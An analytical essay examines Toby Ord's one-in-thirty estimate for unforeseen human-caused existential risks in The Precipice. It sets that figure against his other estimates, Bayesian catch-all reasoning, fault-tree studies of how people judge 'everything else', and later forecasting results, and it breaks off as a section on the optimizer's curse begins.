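# Toby Ord's one-in-thirty estimate for unforeseen existential risks

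## What did Ord estimate, and what does the number cover?

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord examines ways humanity could lose its future, from asteroids to artificial intelligence, and estimates the probability of each. He puts the total risk over the next hundred years at about one in six. That total includes a risk of about one in thirty from dangers that nobody has yet identified. Ord calls these unforeseen anthropogenic risks, where "anthropogenic" means caused by human activity.

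Every figure in the book's list is the probability of an existential catastrophe, which Ord defines as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. An existential risk is a risk that threatens such a catastrophe. Ord counts extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which people never recover, and a dystopia with no way out. A new dark age would not count if people eventually recovered. The figures therefore cover more than the chance of human extinction, though readers often describe them that way. An unforeseen technology that locked the world into permanent tyranny would count towards the one in thirty even if it killed nobody.

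The estimate covers the hundred years from 2020 to about 2120. Ord told Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), in the podcast interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, that he dates a catastrophe to the point of no return, when humanity loses its potential, rather than to the moment when people die. With an asteroid, that would be the last day on which a deflection programme or a food stockpile could still have worked. A catastrophe that passes the point of no return in 2110 therefore counts towards this century's risk, even if the deaths occur in 2200. Ord returned to the subject in *The Precipice Revisited*, almost four years after *The Precipice* was published. The four risks he took up were climate change, nuclear weapons, pandemics and AI, which did not include the unforeseen category.

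### The full list

Table 6.1 of the book lists the estimates together. Aird (2020) copied every row into a public database of existential risk estimates. The percentages below are converted from those estimates.

| Source of existential catastrophe | Ord's estimate for the next 100 years | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
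| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 0.0000001% |
| **Total natural risk** | **1 in 10,000** | **0.01%** |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| "Naturally" arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Unaligned artificial intelligence | 1 in 10 | 10% |
| Unforeseen anthropogenic risks | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
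| Other anthropogenic risks | 1 in 50 | 2% |
| **Total anthropogenic risk** | **1 in 6** | **16.7%** |
| **Total existential risk** | **1 in 6** | **16.7%** |

Ord's estimate for unforeseen risks ties for second highest with his estimate for engineered pandemics, meaning outbreaks of pathogens that people have deliberately made more dangerous. It is a third of his estimate for unaligned AI, meaning AI systems whose goals do not match human ones. It is about 33 times his estimate for either nuclear war or climate change, and about 300 times his estimate for all natural risks combined.

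Ord deliberately left out a row for unforeseen natural risks. Humanity has survived some 2,000 centuries of natural risks, and Ord pointed out to Wiblin and colleagues that this record limits the danger from undiscovered natural causes as well as known ones. No such record exists for what people may build in the coming decades, so unforeseen risks from that source need a separate entry.

### "Unforeseen" and "other"

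The two rows near the bottom of the table cover different things, but they are easy to treat as one. Robert Wiblin did so when he read the figures out to Ord in the interview, giving "everything else" as one in thirty or one in twenty. If the two are independent, they combine to about one in nineteen.

"Other anthropogenic risks" are dangers that Ord can name and describe. Aird's *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* (2020) lists five: dystopian scenarios, nanotechnology, "back contamination" by microbes that a space mission brings back from another planet, aliens, and the most radical scientific experiments. Ord gives only a combined figure for the group, 1 in 50. Split evenly, that would be 1 in 250 each, four times his estimate for nuclear war. An even split is unlikely, and Aird infers that Ord must rate at least some of the five, most likely dystopia and nanotechnology,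 far above nuclear war or climate change.

The unforeseen row is a catch-all for ways human activity might destroy humanity's potential that no other row covers. Nanotechnology is speculative, but somebody has thought of it, so it belongs in the "other" row.

The boundary between unforeseen and environmental risks is less clear. "Other environmental damage" includes overpopulation, resource depletion and biodiversity loss. But ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in the research review *Extinction of the human species*, reports Ord as arguing that continuing environmental damage is itself a source of unknown threats. An undiscovered ecological danger could therefore fit in either row. The overlap hardly affects the numbers, because the environmental estimate is only 1 in 1,000, compared with 1 in 30 for unforeseen risks.

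### What kind of number it is

Ord's one in thirty is a credence, a person's degree of belief in a claim, stated as a probability, because nobody can count how often civilisations like this one meet with disaster. Ord separates his credences from the scientific figures in the book. Where astronomers have worked out the chance that an asteroid more than ten kilometres across will hit the Earth, he reports their number and regards it as reliable. He told Wiblin and colleagues that he used the table to try to "cordon off" his own subjective estimates. Even the asteroid row requires some subjective judgement, because the astronomers' figure doesn't cover whether people could deflect the asteroid or live on stored food after the impact.

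Ord published his numbers because he thought it almost irresponsible to write a whole book using only words like "serious" and "severe." A "serious" risk might be one in a million, which is still enough to justify wearing a seatbelt, or it might be thousands of times larger, and readers couldn't tell which he meant. He did not think his chapters would compel readers to arrive at the same numbers.

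It is less clear how Ord got from the evidence to the figures. Four participants in a red-teaming exercise wrote *A Critique of The Precipice* about the chapter containing the table. *A Critique of The Precipice* describes his method as plausibility judgements that draw on intuition, general knowledge and expert opinion. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks it reasonable to see some guesswork in the figures. Both descriptions apply to the whole table, but most strongly to the unforeseen row. The asteroid estimate is based on a survey of the sky, and the AI estimate is based on the views of AI researchers. The unforeseen estimate is based on a general argument about technology, and Ord had no specialists in the danger to ask.

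### How wide is the uncertainty?

Ord writes in the table's caption that the estimates "should be treated as representing the right order of magnitude" and that each "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". For the estimate for unforeseen risks, that gives a range from 1 in 90 to 1 in 10.

The factor of three probably comes from Ord's use of powers of ten for most of his entries, as a reader explained in a comment on Aird's post. On a logarithmic scale, the halfway point between two neighbouring powers of ten is a factor of √10, or about 3.2, from each, so an estimate that is off by more than that should have been a different power of ten. This reasoning suits the 1 in 1,000 entries better than 1 in 30, which is almost exactly halfway between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100. Saying that 1 in 30 has the right order of magnitude therefore means that the true risk is somewhere between those two.

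Only some comparisons in the table hold up if the estimates can be off by a factor of three. The gap between "unforeseen" (1 in 30) and "other" (1 in 50) is well inside that margin, so the estimates don't reliably show which is larger. But even with the low end for unforeseen risks (1 in 90) and the high end for nuclear war (1 in 333), the risk from unforeseen causes is nearly four times as large.

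All of this assumes that a factor of three covers the uncertainty in Ord's estimates, which Aird doubts. His first reaction was "Only a factor of 3?!", and he wondered whether Ord meant that the estimates could easily be off by a factor of three and, less easily, by ten or fifty. He suggests that for existential risks it may be right to stay uncertain about the order of magnitude, even after years of research. He allows that this varies with the risk, since asteroid estimates are based on data and models. He also notes that some of Ord's estimates are so high that the true risk could be a hundred times smaller but not a hundred times greater.

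The unforeseen entry is one of these. Multiplying it by thirty would make catastrophe certain, so any very large error must be an overestimate. Dividing it by fifty, the outer end of Aird's half-joking range, gives 1 in 1,500, which is below Ord's figure for nuclear war. For the total risk, the reviewer of *The Precipice* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews argues that a reader who thinks unprecedented events call for more scepticism could end up at one in 1,000, where Ord has one in six. That gap comes from a disagreement about method, which a margin of error around Ord's figure does not capture.

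Aird seems to have the stronger argument, at least for the unforeseen row. Ord's caption may be less confident than it first sounds, because "easily" leaves room for errors larger than a factor of three. But a judgement of this kind can't support treating 1 in 90 as a lower bound.

### Efforts to reduce the risk

Ord expects humanity to recognise these dangers and act on some of them, and the figures in his table already allow for that. He told Wiblin and colleagues that if the world carried on mostly ignoring the risks, his best guess for the total would be about one in three. He compared this to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun at present. He thought people would probably remove one, and could remove both if they made a serious, organised effort.

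Ord preferred the lower figure as the headline because "business as usual" is hard to define (it could mean the same spending or the same trend in spending), whereas the plain probability that something will happen needs no such definition. He conceded that one in three might, in some sense, be the better number to lead with, because it shows how much there is to gain.

Ord's allowance for future effort is harder to interpret for unforeseen risks than for the others. When the interviewers asked why he expected people to respond, Ord talked about AI and engineered pandemics, where he thinks maturing technology and near misses will produce signs too strong to ignore. People would have less time to respond to a danger nobody has identified, because they would have to notice it first. Ord gave the one-in-three figure only for the total risk, so it is unclear whether he would also double the one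 in thirty.

### How the entries combine

The rows of the table sum to 19.0%, which is closer to one in five than to Ord's total of one in six. Adding them is correct only if no two of the catastrophes could be due to happen in the same future. Otherwise the sum counts some futures twice, such as those in which an engineered pandemic would have caused an existential catastrophe if AI had not already done so.

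The usual starting point is to treat the entries as independent, so that learning about one says nothing about the rest. The chance of escaping all of them is then the product of the chances of escaping each:

9/10 × 29/30 × 29/30 × 49/50 × (999/1,000)³ × (9,999/10,000)² ≈ 0.822

The factors are, in order, AI, engineered pandemics, unforeseen risks, other anthropogenic risks, the three 1 in 1,000 entries and the two 1 in 10,000 entries. Asteroids and stellar explosions are too small to affect the result noticeably. The total risk is about 17.8%, or 1 in 5.6, which Ord gives as one in six.

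Without the unforeseen entry, the same calculation gives 15.0%, or 1 in 6.7, so the entry adds about 2.8 percentage points. This is a little less than the 3.3% Ord assigns to it, because in 15% of futures something else would have destroyed humanity's potential anyway. On Ord's figures, roughly a sixth of the total risk comes from things that nobody has thought of.

Assuming independence is convenient, but Ord's own remarks count against it. The book has a chapter on how risks compare and combine, and *A Critique of The Precipice* calls its mathematics of combination "very solid", while finding fault with other parts of the chapter. Ord also discusses causes that contribute to several risks at once. In a passage that Aird quotes, he guesses that "something like a tenth" of all existential risk would disappear if the great powers were certain not to fight each other this century. A tenth of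 one in six is about 1.7 percentage points. The nuclear war row accounts for only 0.1 points, so most of the danger from great-power war must be spread across other rows, perhaps including the unforeseen one.

Risks that share a cause tend to occur in the same possible futures. Because humanity can lose its potential only once, this overlap lowers the total below the 17.8% that independence would give. If the overlap were complete, the total would equal the largest entry, the 10% for AI, and unforeseen risks would add nothing. Ord's one in six is consistent with either independence and some rounding or a modest amount of overlap, and the estimates are too rough to tell which.

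His factor of three matters more to the total than the choice between them. If the other rows stay fixed and the risks are again assumed to be independent, the total falls to 16.0% with unforeseen risks at 1 in 90 and rises to 23.5% with them at 1 in 10.

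## Why one in thirty, and not much less or much more?

Ord's main reason for not going lower is that people have been bad at foreseeing such dangers. In *The Precipice* he imagines asking the scientists of 1930 to list the existential risks of the next hundred years, and argues that they would have missed most of those in his book. Michael Dickens (2020), in *The Importance of Unknown Existential Risks*, quotes the passage and its endnote, which gives the dates. Physicists discovered nuclear fission only in 1938. Biologists first demonstrated genetic engineering in the 1960s. The computer did not exist in 1930, and scientists began to discuss AI seriously in the 1950s. The idea of man-made global warming dates from 1896, but it gained support only in the 1960s and wide recognition as a danger in the 1980s.

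Ord made the same argument in his March 2020 interview with Wiblin and colleagues. He said that people living 50 or 100 years ago would have found it very hard to name what now look like the greatest risks, and that those who tried "didn't do that well". He therefore did not want to attribute nearly all of the danger to risks that people can already see.

The 1930 argument gives a reason to think that a good share of the total risk is still unforeseen, but the probability it implies depends on how large the known risks are. Someone who thinks every named risk is a tenth of what Ord says could accept the argument and arrive at about one in 300. In 2015, Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong put unknown risks at 0.1% over a century, the only earlier estimate that Dickens found. That is about a thirtieth of Ord's figure, but ten times their figure for anything else except AI.

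Taken literally, the 1930 argument would support a much larger share for unforeseen risks than Ord gives. AI and engineered pandemics make up about 85% of the risk he assigns to named human causes, and on his account the scientists of 1930 could have listed neither. Yet unforeseen risks are only about a sixth of his total. The comparison may understate a little what people could have foreseen in 1930, because governments had signed a treaty against germ warfare in 1925 and somebody might have extrapolated from that. The 1930 list also needed to cover only the years to 2030, while Ord's figures run to about 2120. No existential catastrophe has happened with four years left, so a blank list would have been correct so far, though that could be luck.

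### The case against a higher number

Ord admitted in the interview that he had "less ability to defend" his figure against someone who wanted to raise it. Three reasons against a higher figure came up, and the interviewers supplied two of them.

Arden Koehler suggested that the estimate is not higher because it covers only a century. Unknown dangers would probably be the likeliest cause of a catastrophe over a million years, but they have little time to appear in a hundred. Ord thought that could be right and added that he hopes humanity will start "getting our act together" within the century, a hope already built into his other figures. Robert Wiblin proposed that the named categories are so broad that little lies outside them, since AI covers computing, pandemics cover the life sciences and nuclear weapons cover physics. The conversation moved on before Ord gave a view on this.

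Dickens describes humanity getting its act together as Ord's main reason for not giving a higher estimate. Ord put it less strongly in the transcript, calling it "one thing that is helpful" and acknowledging that it might be wrong.

The horizon and the hope of better behaviour also apply to AI risk, which Ord still puts at one in ten. The horizon is a somewhat stronger reason for a low estimate of unforeseen risks, because somebody still has to think of the dangerous thing and invent it, and it has to become powerful enough to matter before 2120.

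Wiblin's reason is more specific and seems the best of the three. A commenter on Dickens's essay made a similar point, adding that the broad categories could still contain undiscovered dangers, such as new ways for AI to cause a catastrophe, which would count towards the AI row. Dickens tried to work out whether the known risks cover all the possibilities, and gave up after about a dozen categories. One was a worldwide loss of the motivation to reproduce, which does not obviously belong to any of Wiblin's three sciences. So the named categories probably cover a lot of the possibilities, but nobody has shown how much, and this is compatible with an unforeseen risk of one in ten as well as one in 300.

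### Are newer dangers larger?

Dickens thinks the true figure could be higher than Ord's. He notes that in Ord's table, natural risks have the lowest estimates, risks that emerged in the twentieth century have higher ones, and risks from technology that does not exist yet have the highest. If the trend continues, technologies nobody has thought of could be more dangerous still. He gives this argument no more than a 50% chance of being correct.

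He also sets out a rival explanation, that all existential risks may be unlikely and the recent ones look larger because people start with poor priors (beliefs before seeing the evidence) about things they understand badly. Asteroids once seemed a very plausible cause of human extinction. People then lowered their estimate because of humanity's long record of survival, but no such record exists for AI. Dickens is not persuaded, partly because modern technology has no precedent and the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war more than once.

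The rival explanation, that ignorance inflates the estimates, deserves more weight than Ord gives it. Nobody has measured these risks, so the table shows a pattern in his judgements, and his highest estimates are for the dangers with the least data. The table would look the same under this explanation as it would if technology were becoming more dangerous.

Some dangers proved smaller than feared once people studied them. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that scientists confirmed only in 1960 that asteroids cause impact craters, and proposed in 1980 that one had killed the dinosaurs. Astronomers then searched the sky, and Ord now estimates the risk from asteroids at one in a million. American satellites looking for Soviet nuclear tests found gamma-ray bursts, enormous flashes of radiation from distant galaxies, which also turned out to be a negligible threat. Both hazards are natural, so they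 do not refute a claim about technology, but they were discovered recently and have some of the smallest risk estimates in the table. Ord said he saw no particular sign that the supply of new risks was running out, and that somebody ought to plot the discoveries over time to find out.

Nuclear weapons are the most instructive case. From 1945, people feared that a nuclear war might end humanity, mainly through fallout. Ord said in the interview that fallout from even the largest Cold War arsenals turned out not to threaten extinction. Nuclear winter, in which soot high in the atmosphere darkens and cools the planet, came up only in 1982 and 1983, nearly four decades after the first nuclear weapons. Dickens takes the delay as a sign that humanity may already be able to destroy itself in some way that nobody has noticed. Aird added in a comment on the essay that people had worried about the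 wrong mechanisms, so other newly discovered dangers may also prove minor. He considered both lessons weak evidence.

The later history supports Aird a little. Ord lowered his estimate for nuclear war while researching the book, because scientists now working on nuclear winter do not expect it to cause extinction, and it is hard to see why society would collapse in a place like New Zealand. His one in 1,000 comes from a 5% chance of full-scale war and a 2% chance that such a war would end humanity's potential. He still worries mostly about effects that nobody has modelled, but he has already counted those in the nuclear row. Nuclear winter shows that experts can overlook a mechanism for decades, which is different from overlooking a whole source of danger.

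### Experts who failed to see a technology coming

Ord's book also cites three well-known failures of technological forecasting to argue against trusting scientists who confidently declare a technology impossible or far off. These failures bear on unforeseen risks as well, since people who do not expect a technology are unlikely to prepare for its dangers. Aird (2020), in *Failures in technology forecasting?*, found all three cases less clear-cut than they first appear, largely by reading Ord's own footnotes.

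- In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine", and Ord writes that Leo Szilard had the idea of the chain reaction the next morning. The footnote adds that Rutherford's remark had annoyed Szilard into looking for one, that the exact timing is in dispute, and that Rutherford may have been hiding what he saw as a possible weapon.
- Enrico Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility" in 1939, four years before he was overseeing a reactor. He explained at the time that he meant ten per cent. A good forecaster who says ten per cent will see the thing happen one time in ten.
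- Wilbur Wright is supposed to have predicted in 1901 that nobody would fly for fifty years. The evidence is a speech that Wright gave in 1908, when the story made the achievement sound more remarkable.

Aird worries more about selection, because someone who looks for embarrassing forecasts will find a few whether experts are right 99% or 1% of the time.

One commenter replied that the Rutherford story is better evidence than Aird allowed, because Rutherford's dismissal set off the discovery, which shows how unpredictable technology is. Another pointed out that Fermi still thought a chain reaction was probably impossible four years before the reactor, so most of the information he needed was not available to him. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on a study of sudden jumps in technology, replied to the point about selection. He argued that if there have been only about 100 important technologies,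 and nuclear weapons and aeroplanes both took nearly everyone by surprise, the chance that another will do so is at least 2%, however carefully somebody picked the examples. Aird called this a good point that he had not really thought about, and partly accepted the objection about Rutherford. He still maintained that the cases are weaker evidence than Ord's main text implies, which is a modest claim and seems correct.

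These examples are even weaker evidence for the unforeseen row. Kokotajlo's 2% is the chance of a surprising technology, and most surprising technologies could not destroy humanity's potential. Rutherford, Fermi and Wright misjudged the feasibility or timing of ideas that people already had, whereas Ord's row covers dangers that nobody has proposed.

### What survival proves

Humanity has survived for about 2,000 centuries, which is long enough to set a tight limit on natural risk. If the natural risk of extinction were 1% per century, the chance of surviving this long would be about two in a billion. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that the record points to a natural risk below one in 2,000 per century. When he applied the same method to the couple of centuries since the industrial revolution, he got a limit of 50% per century, which is too high to rule out much.

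The period since 1945 is shorter again. Suppose the risk from unforeseen human causes has been constant at one in 30 per century. The chance of getting through eighty years without a catastrophe from that source is then

(29/30)^0.8 ≈ 97.3%.

At one in 3,000 per century, a hundredth of Ord's estimate, the chance of surviving eighty years is about 99.97%. We would expect survival at either level of risk. Someone who began by thinking the two figures equally likely would now put 49.3% on one in thirty and 50.7% on one in 3,000. It would take roughly 9,000 years of survival to favour the lower figure by twenty to one. Even a risk of one in three per century would leave a 72% chance of surviving eighty years.

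The frequency of mid-sized disasters, the kind that kill millions, is also evidence. Wiblin said he would have expected many more of them, and that their rarity suggests he is missing something about how people prevent them. Ord agreed that this was somewhat reassuring, but warned that the past is a poor guide if a hundred times as many people gain the ability to do something terrible. Aird, commenting on Dickens's essay, expects better evidence later. If humanity develops highly advanced AI, biotechnology and nanotechnology without a catastrophe, people in 2070 could reasonably conclude that new technology is less dangerous than it seemed, but he did not think anyone could conclude that in 2020.

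### Is mirror life an unforeseen risk?

In December 2024, 38 researchers called in *Science* for a halt to efforts to create mirror life, organisms whose molecules are mirror images of those in ordinary living things (Axios, *Scientists call for halt on creation of "mirror life"*, 2024). Ireland's *Danger in the mirror* (2026) describes this as a warning about an existential risk to humanity, and gives an estimate of 10 to 30 years before anyone could make such an organism. Mirror life was still hypothetical in July 2026 (Ireland, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, 2026).

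Mirror life is not in Ord's table or among the five "other" dangers that Aird lists from the book. Ord also does not mention it in *Why we need worst-case thinking to prevent pandemics* (2020), a *Guardian* extract from the book.

Some people had foreseen the danger of mirror life. Ireland reports that a group of scientists warned about mirror organisms in *Science* in 1992 and urged anyone who planned to make them to think it through first. Hardly anyone followed this up. James Smith, one of the few people working on the danger, told 80,000 Hours that the idea dates from the 1800s and that earlier authors had mentioned the risks only in passing. According to *Biological risk from the mirror world*, the biologist George Church, who later signed the 2024 warning, at first told *WIRED* in 2010 that mirror pathogens could not infect people. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded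 $4 million to a group that wanted to build mirror cells. If a panel of scientists had listed existential risks in 2020, it would very probably have left out mirror life.

Ord's 1930 argument treats global warming in much the same way. Someone had raised the possibility by 1896, but it had little support in 1930, so he uses it as an example of how much scientists of the day would have missed. By that standard, mirror life counts as a miss in 2020, so Ord's argument gained a new example less than five years after the book came out. His unforeseen row has a stricter standard because it includes only dangers that no other row covers.

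Engineered pandemics is the obvious alternative, though the fit is imperfect. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that most of the risk in that row came from people who set out to cause mass death. He expected little from accidents in well-meant research, since an escaped strain would not be very different from the wild one. That reasoning fails for mirror life, which researchers pursued out of curiosity and for its possible uses, and which the 2024 signatories called "a radical departure from known life". On the other hand, Ord wrote in the *Guardian* extract that it would be optimistic to assume biotechnology "holds only familiar dangers". He also told Wiblin that he had held back "quite a lot" about the worst biological possibilities, so he may have allowed for dangers he chose not to describe.

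Mirror life still seems to belong in the engineered pandemics row of Ord's table, because the harm would come from an infectious organism that people had made. If so, it supports Wiblin's point about broad categories more than it supports a high figure for unforeseen risks, because the table already had a place for a risk that surprised most of the biologists who looked into it.

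## Can a probability be justified for dangers no one has described?

Ord's entry for unforeseen risks is a catch-all, and philosophers of science encountered the problem of catch-alls in Bayesian accounts of science. In these accounts, researchers hold a credence in each theory and revise it as evidence comes in. The credences have to add up to 100%, but researchers can list only the theories that somebody has thought of. In 1970 Abner Shimony proposed reserving some probability for the hypothesis that every theory on the list is false.

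The reserve has to be larger than zero because of how Bayesian updating works. After evidence E, the new probability of a hypothesis H is

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E).

Someone who gave unforeseen dangers a probability of zero could never come to believe in one, whatever the evidence, because Bayesian updating can't raise a probability that starts at zero.

The rules of probability do not determine how much probability to set aside for unforeseen dangers. Ord estimates a 15% chance that the dangers he lists will destroy humanity's potential within the century. The other 85% has to be divided between an unforeseen catastrophe and no catastrophe. Ord assigns them roughly 3% and 82%, but 0.01% and 84.99% would also satisfy the rules, as would 60% and 25%.

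It is also hard to say what a catch-all predicts. Newton's theory implies where Mars will be next month, but "some theory nobody has thought of" implies nothing in particular. To avoid this problem, Wesley Salmon suggested in 1990 comparing only the named theories with each other. The catch-all affects their updated probabilities only through P(E), which cancels out when one is divided by another. This works for choosing between theories, but Ord needs more than comparisons. He could still say that AI is three times as dangerous as engineered pandemics, but he would have no total and no estimate for unforeseen risks.

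The problem is still open. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), which combines rival views about what makes a system conscious, considers reserving some credence for an "Unknown Theory X". The same difficulty arises there, because nobody knows what probability to give this theory or what it would predict. The paper adds that many theories nobody has thought of would fit under its more general categories, much as Wiblin suggested about Ord's table.

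### Is the category even coherent?

Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Beyond Uncertainty*, study how people should reason when they know they may have overlooked some possibilities. One of their examples is the early industrialists, who could not have taken a global greenhouse effect into account. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that a catch-all covering every other way the world might be makes sense. To define "everything else", a person would need some grasp of the full set of possibilities, which by assumption includes some they cannot conceive of.

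Steele and Stefánsson are more sympathetic to a modest version, which covers only what a person thinks they might have left out. They accept that people can have credences in quite abstract propositions without being able to spell them out. Ord's category of unforeseen risks seems to be modest in this sense. He cannot describe the cause, but he has specified the outcome, the period and that humans would be responsible. If such a catastrophe happened, anyone left to investigate could tell that it belonged in the category. The category is therefore coherent enough, and the remaining problem is how to justify the number he gives it.

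Researchers also disagree about how such an estimate should change when someone discovers a new danger. In *Unforeseen Evidence*, Piermont (2019) gives the example of a patient who learns something he had never considered. Ordinary updating cannot handle this because the patient had no earlier probability to update, so Piermont proposes an extended rule. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, Chloé de Canson defends the ordinary Bayesian approach and its catch-all hypotheses. She argues that becoming aware of a possibility means drawing a finer distinction within what one already believed possible.

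Suppose a new danger turns up tomorrow and Ord puts its risk at one in 100. If he subtracts this from his one-in-thirty reserve for unforeseen risks, about 2.3% is left. But he might also think the discovery shows that such dangers are more common than he had supposed, and leave the reserve at 3.3% or raise it. The rules of probability don't determine which he should do. John Earman pointed out in 1992 that always subtracting from the reserve leaves less and less for each new theory.

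### Can past discoveries give an estimate?

Steele and Stefánsson describe a model by the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin in which people decide how much probability to reserve for unforeseen possibilities according to how often they have overlooked things before. Ord's 1930 thought experiment is an informal version of this reasoning.

There is a standard formula for estimating what a sample has missed, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. The chance that the next observation will be of a new type is about

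n₁ / N,

where N is the number of observations so far and n₁ is the number of types seen exactly once. If a biologist catches 100 butterflies and 20 of them are the only one of their species in the net, the chance that the next butterfly will be a new species is about 20%.

The formula does not work for existential risks. Suppose there are ten known human-made dangers and each was discovered once. Then n₁ and N are both ten, and the formula gives a 100% chance that the next danger discovered will be new. But this is true by definition, since people do not discover what they already know. We could instead count independent warnings, so a danger that several people noticed separately would count several times. That would usefully measure how thoroughly people have searched, but warnings are not a random sample of dangers.

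To justify his one in thirty, Ord needs to estimate both how many undiscovered dangers remain and how likely each is to end humanity's potential. The figure could mean a single new danger with a one in 30 chance of doing so, or ten new dangers with a chance of about one in 300 each. The butterfly formula estimates only the number of dangers. We can't fix this by counting existential catastrophes instead of discoveries, because none has happened.

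### How people treat "everything else"

If the number has to come from judgement, it matters how well people judge catch-all categories. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start, and asked how many of every 100 failures each reason would account for. The full diagram had six named causes and a seventh entry for all other problems. Other groups saw a diagram without three of the named causes. Those causes now belonged under "all other problems", so these groups should have given that entry a higher figure.

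| Diagram | Average given to "all other problems" | Amount needed to cover the missing causes |
|---|---|---|
| All six named causes | 7.8% | n/a |
| Starting system, ignition and vandalism missing | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Battery, fuel system and other engine problems missing | 22.7% | 61.1% |

People gave the catch-all category only about a third of the probability it should have had and spread the rest over the listed causes. Experienced mechanics were also insensitive to the missing causes. Splitting one cause into two raised the total probability people gave it.

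Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained results like these in *Support Theory* (1994). They argued that people judge descriptions of events, and that a more detailed description brings more reasons to mind. In one of their studies, students estimated on average that natural causes account for 58% of deaths. When the researchers asked about heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the answers added up to 73%.

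I would not triple Ord's estimate for unforeseen risks to about one in ten, as a direct application of the car experiment would suggest. The people in the experiment were dividing up failures that had already happened, so any share they failed to give the catch-all category had to go to the others. Ord was not dividing up a fixed total, so he could raise one row of his table without lowering another. He had also thought specifically about what his list might be missing.

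Tversky and Koehler's result, however, suggests that the total may be too high. Ord gives known dangers many separate rows, and he might have arrived at less than 15% if he had made a single estimate for them all. Taken together, the experiments suggest that unforeseen risks deserve a larger share of Ord's total, but they leave open whether the total should be smaller. They also suggest that he could raise the unforeseen figure without learning anything, by splitting it into new physics, new social technologies and so on.

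### What other people have estimated

The 0.1% estimate in Pamlin and Armstrong's *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation* (2015) uses a different definition. Its "unknown consequences" category covers risks that each look very unlikely. Some of the examples are easy to describe, such as a pollutant that makes everyone sterile, computer games so addictive that people die playing them, and signals that attract hostile aliens. Ord would put at least the aliens in his "other" row. The category also includes risks that nobody can yet conceive of, which makes it broader than Ord's.

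Pamlin and Armstrong's 0.1% is the chance of what they call an infinite impact, meaning that all human life ends or civilisation collapses into great suffering and never recovers. They also give a 5% chance of reaching a threshold from which such an outcome could follow. Ord's 3.3% is much closer to the 5%, though his definition of existential catastrophe is closer to an infinite impact. Much of the disagreement may therefore be about how often humanity would recover from an unforeseen disaster. Pamlin and Armstrong's figures imply that it would recover about 49 times out of 50.

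They say that no actual data exists and that the figures are experts' best guesses, though they think these at least give a preliminary order of magnitude. They mention the apparent absence of alien civilisations as possible evidence, since it might mean that intelligent species tend to destroy themselves, but call such methods very speculative. They thank Ord, among others, for his input, so the two estimates are not entirely independent.

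The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament allows a rougher comparison. Forecasters spent months estimating risks and trying to persuade each other. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, quotes the median estimates of human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting other events, gave 1% in total and 0.38% for AI. Experts gave 6% and 3%. The tournament's report adds medians for nuclear war (0.074% from superforecasters and 0.55% from experts) and engineered pathogens (0.01% and 1%). Subtracting AI, nuclear war and engineered pathogens from the totals leaves about 0.5% for the superforecasters and 1.5% for the experts.

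These remainders are not really estimates of unforeseen risk, because medians do not add up the way one person's probabilities do. Imagine three forecasters and three causes. Each forecaster gives 3% to a different cause and nothing to the other two. The median for every cause is zero, but the median total is 3%. Subtracting the medians for the causes from the median total would leave 3% for unknown causes, although no forecaster gave them any probability. The real remainders also include named dangers such as nanotechnology, and leave out catastrophes that people would survive.

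Still, both remainders are below Ord's figure, and the superforecasters' is about a sixth of it. This is some evidence that his estimate is high, though how people are asked may matter even more. In a survey of 912 college graduates, the median estimate of extinction by 2100 was 5%. When the researchers then gave people from the same sample examples of very unlikely events, such as death by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X", the median fell to one in 15 million.

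### Is there any sound basis for the number?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think numbers like these should not guide governments. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they say a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic in three ways. The first is to use past cases, as insurers do, but no past case is similar enough to human extinction by AI. The second is to use a theory, as astronomers do when they combine physics with observations of small asteroids to estimate how often large ones hit, but no comparable theory exists for technology and politics. The third is personal judgement, which they describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers".

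Their argument is about AI, but it applies more strongly to unforeseen risks. People can at least study AI systems and argue about how they might fail, but they have no mechanism to argue about when nobody has identified the danger.

A good record at forecasting other things would not do much to justify such an estimate either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a probability below 1%. We would need about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the more accurate forecaster would score better under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. So someone who habitually says one in 30 when the true probability is one in 3,000 could still have an excellent record.

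They limit their conclusion to public policy, where governments owe people a justification for restricting their actions. They don't object to such forecasts in academic work or private decisions. Ord wrote his book partly to influence governments, so the criticism applies to him. But it shows only that the one-in-thirty estimate has little authority, not that it is too high. A government that declines to estimate the risk still has to decide how much to spend on reducing it.

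Titotal gives a reason to expect that such guesses are too high. Someone who knows nothing about supervolcanoes might think it arrogant to be 99% sure that Yellowstone will not have a giant eruption in the next 50 years, and so say 5%. The scientific estimate is about one in 14,000. Not knowing an event's probability does not make the event likely. Ord's estimate for unforeseen risks could easily be too high for the same reason, since we know very little about them.

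### The optimizer's curse

In June 2026, the same blogger published a simulation of the optimizer's curse, another source of overestimation. When people rank uncertain estimates, the top one tends to rank first partly because of an error in its favour.

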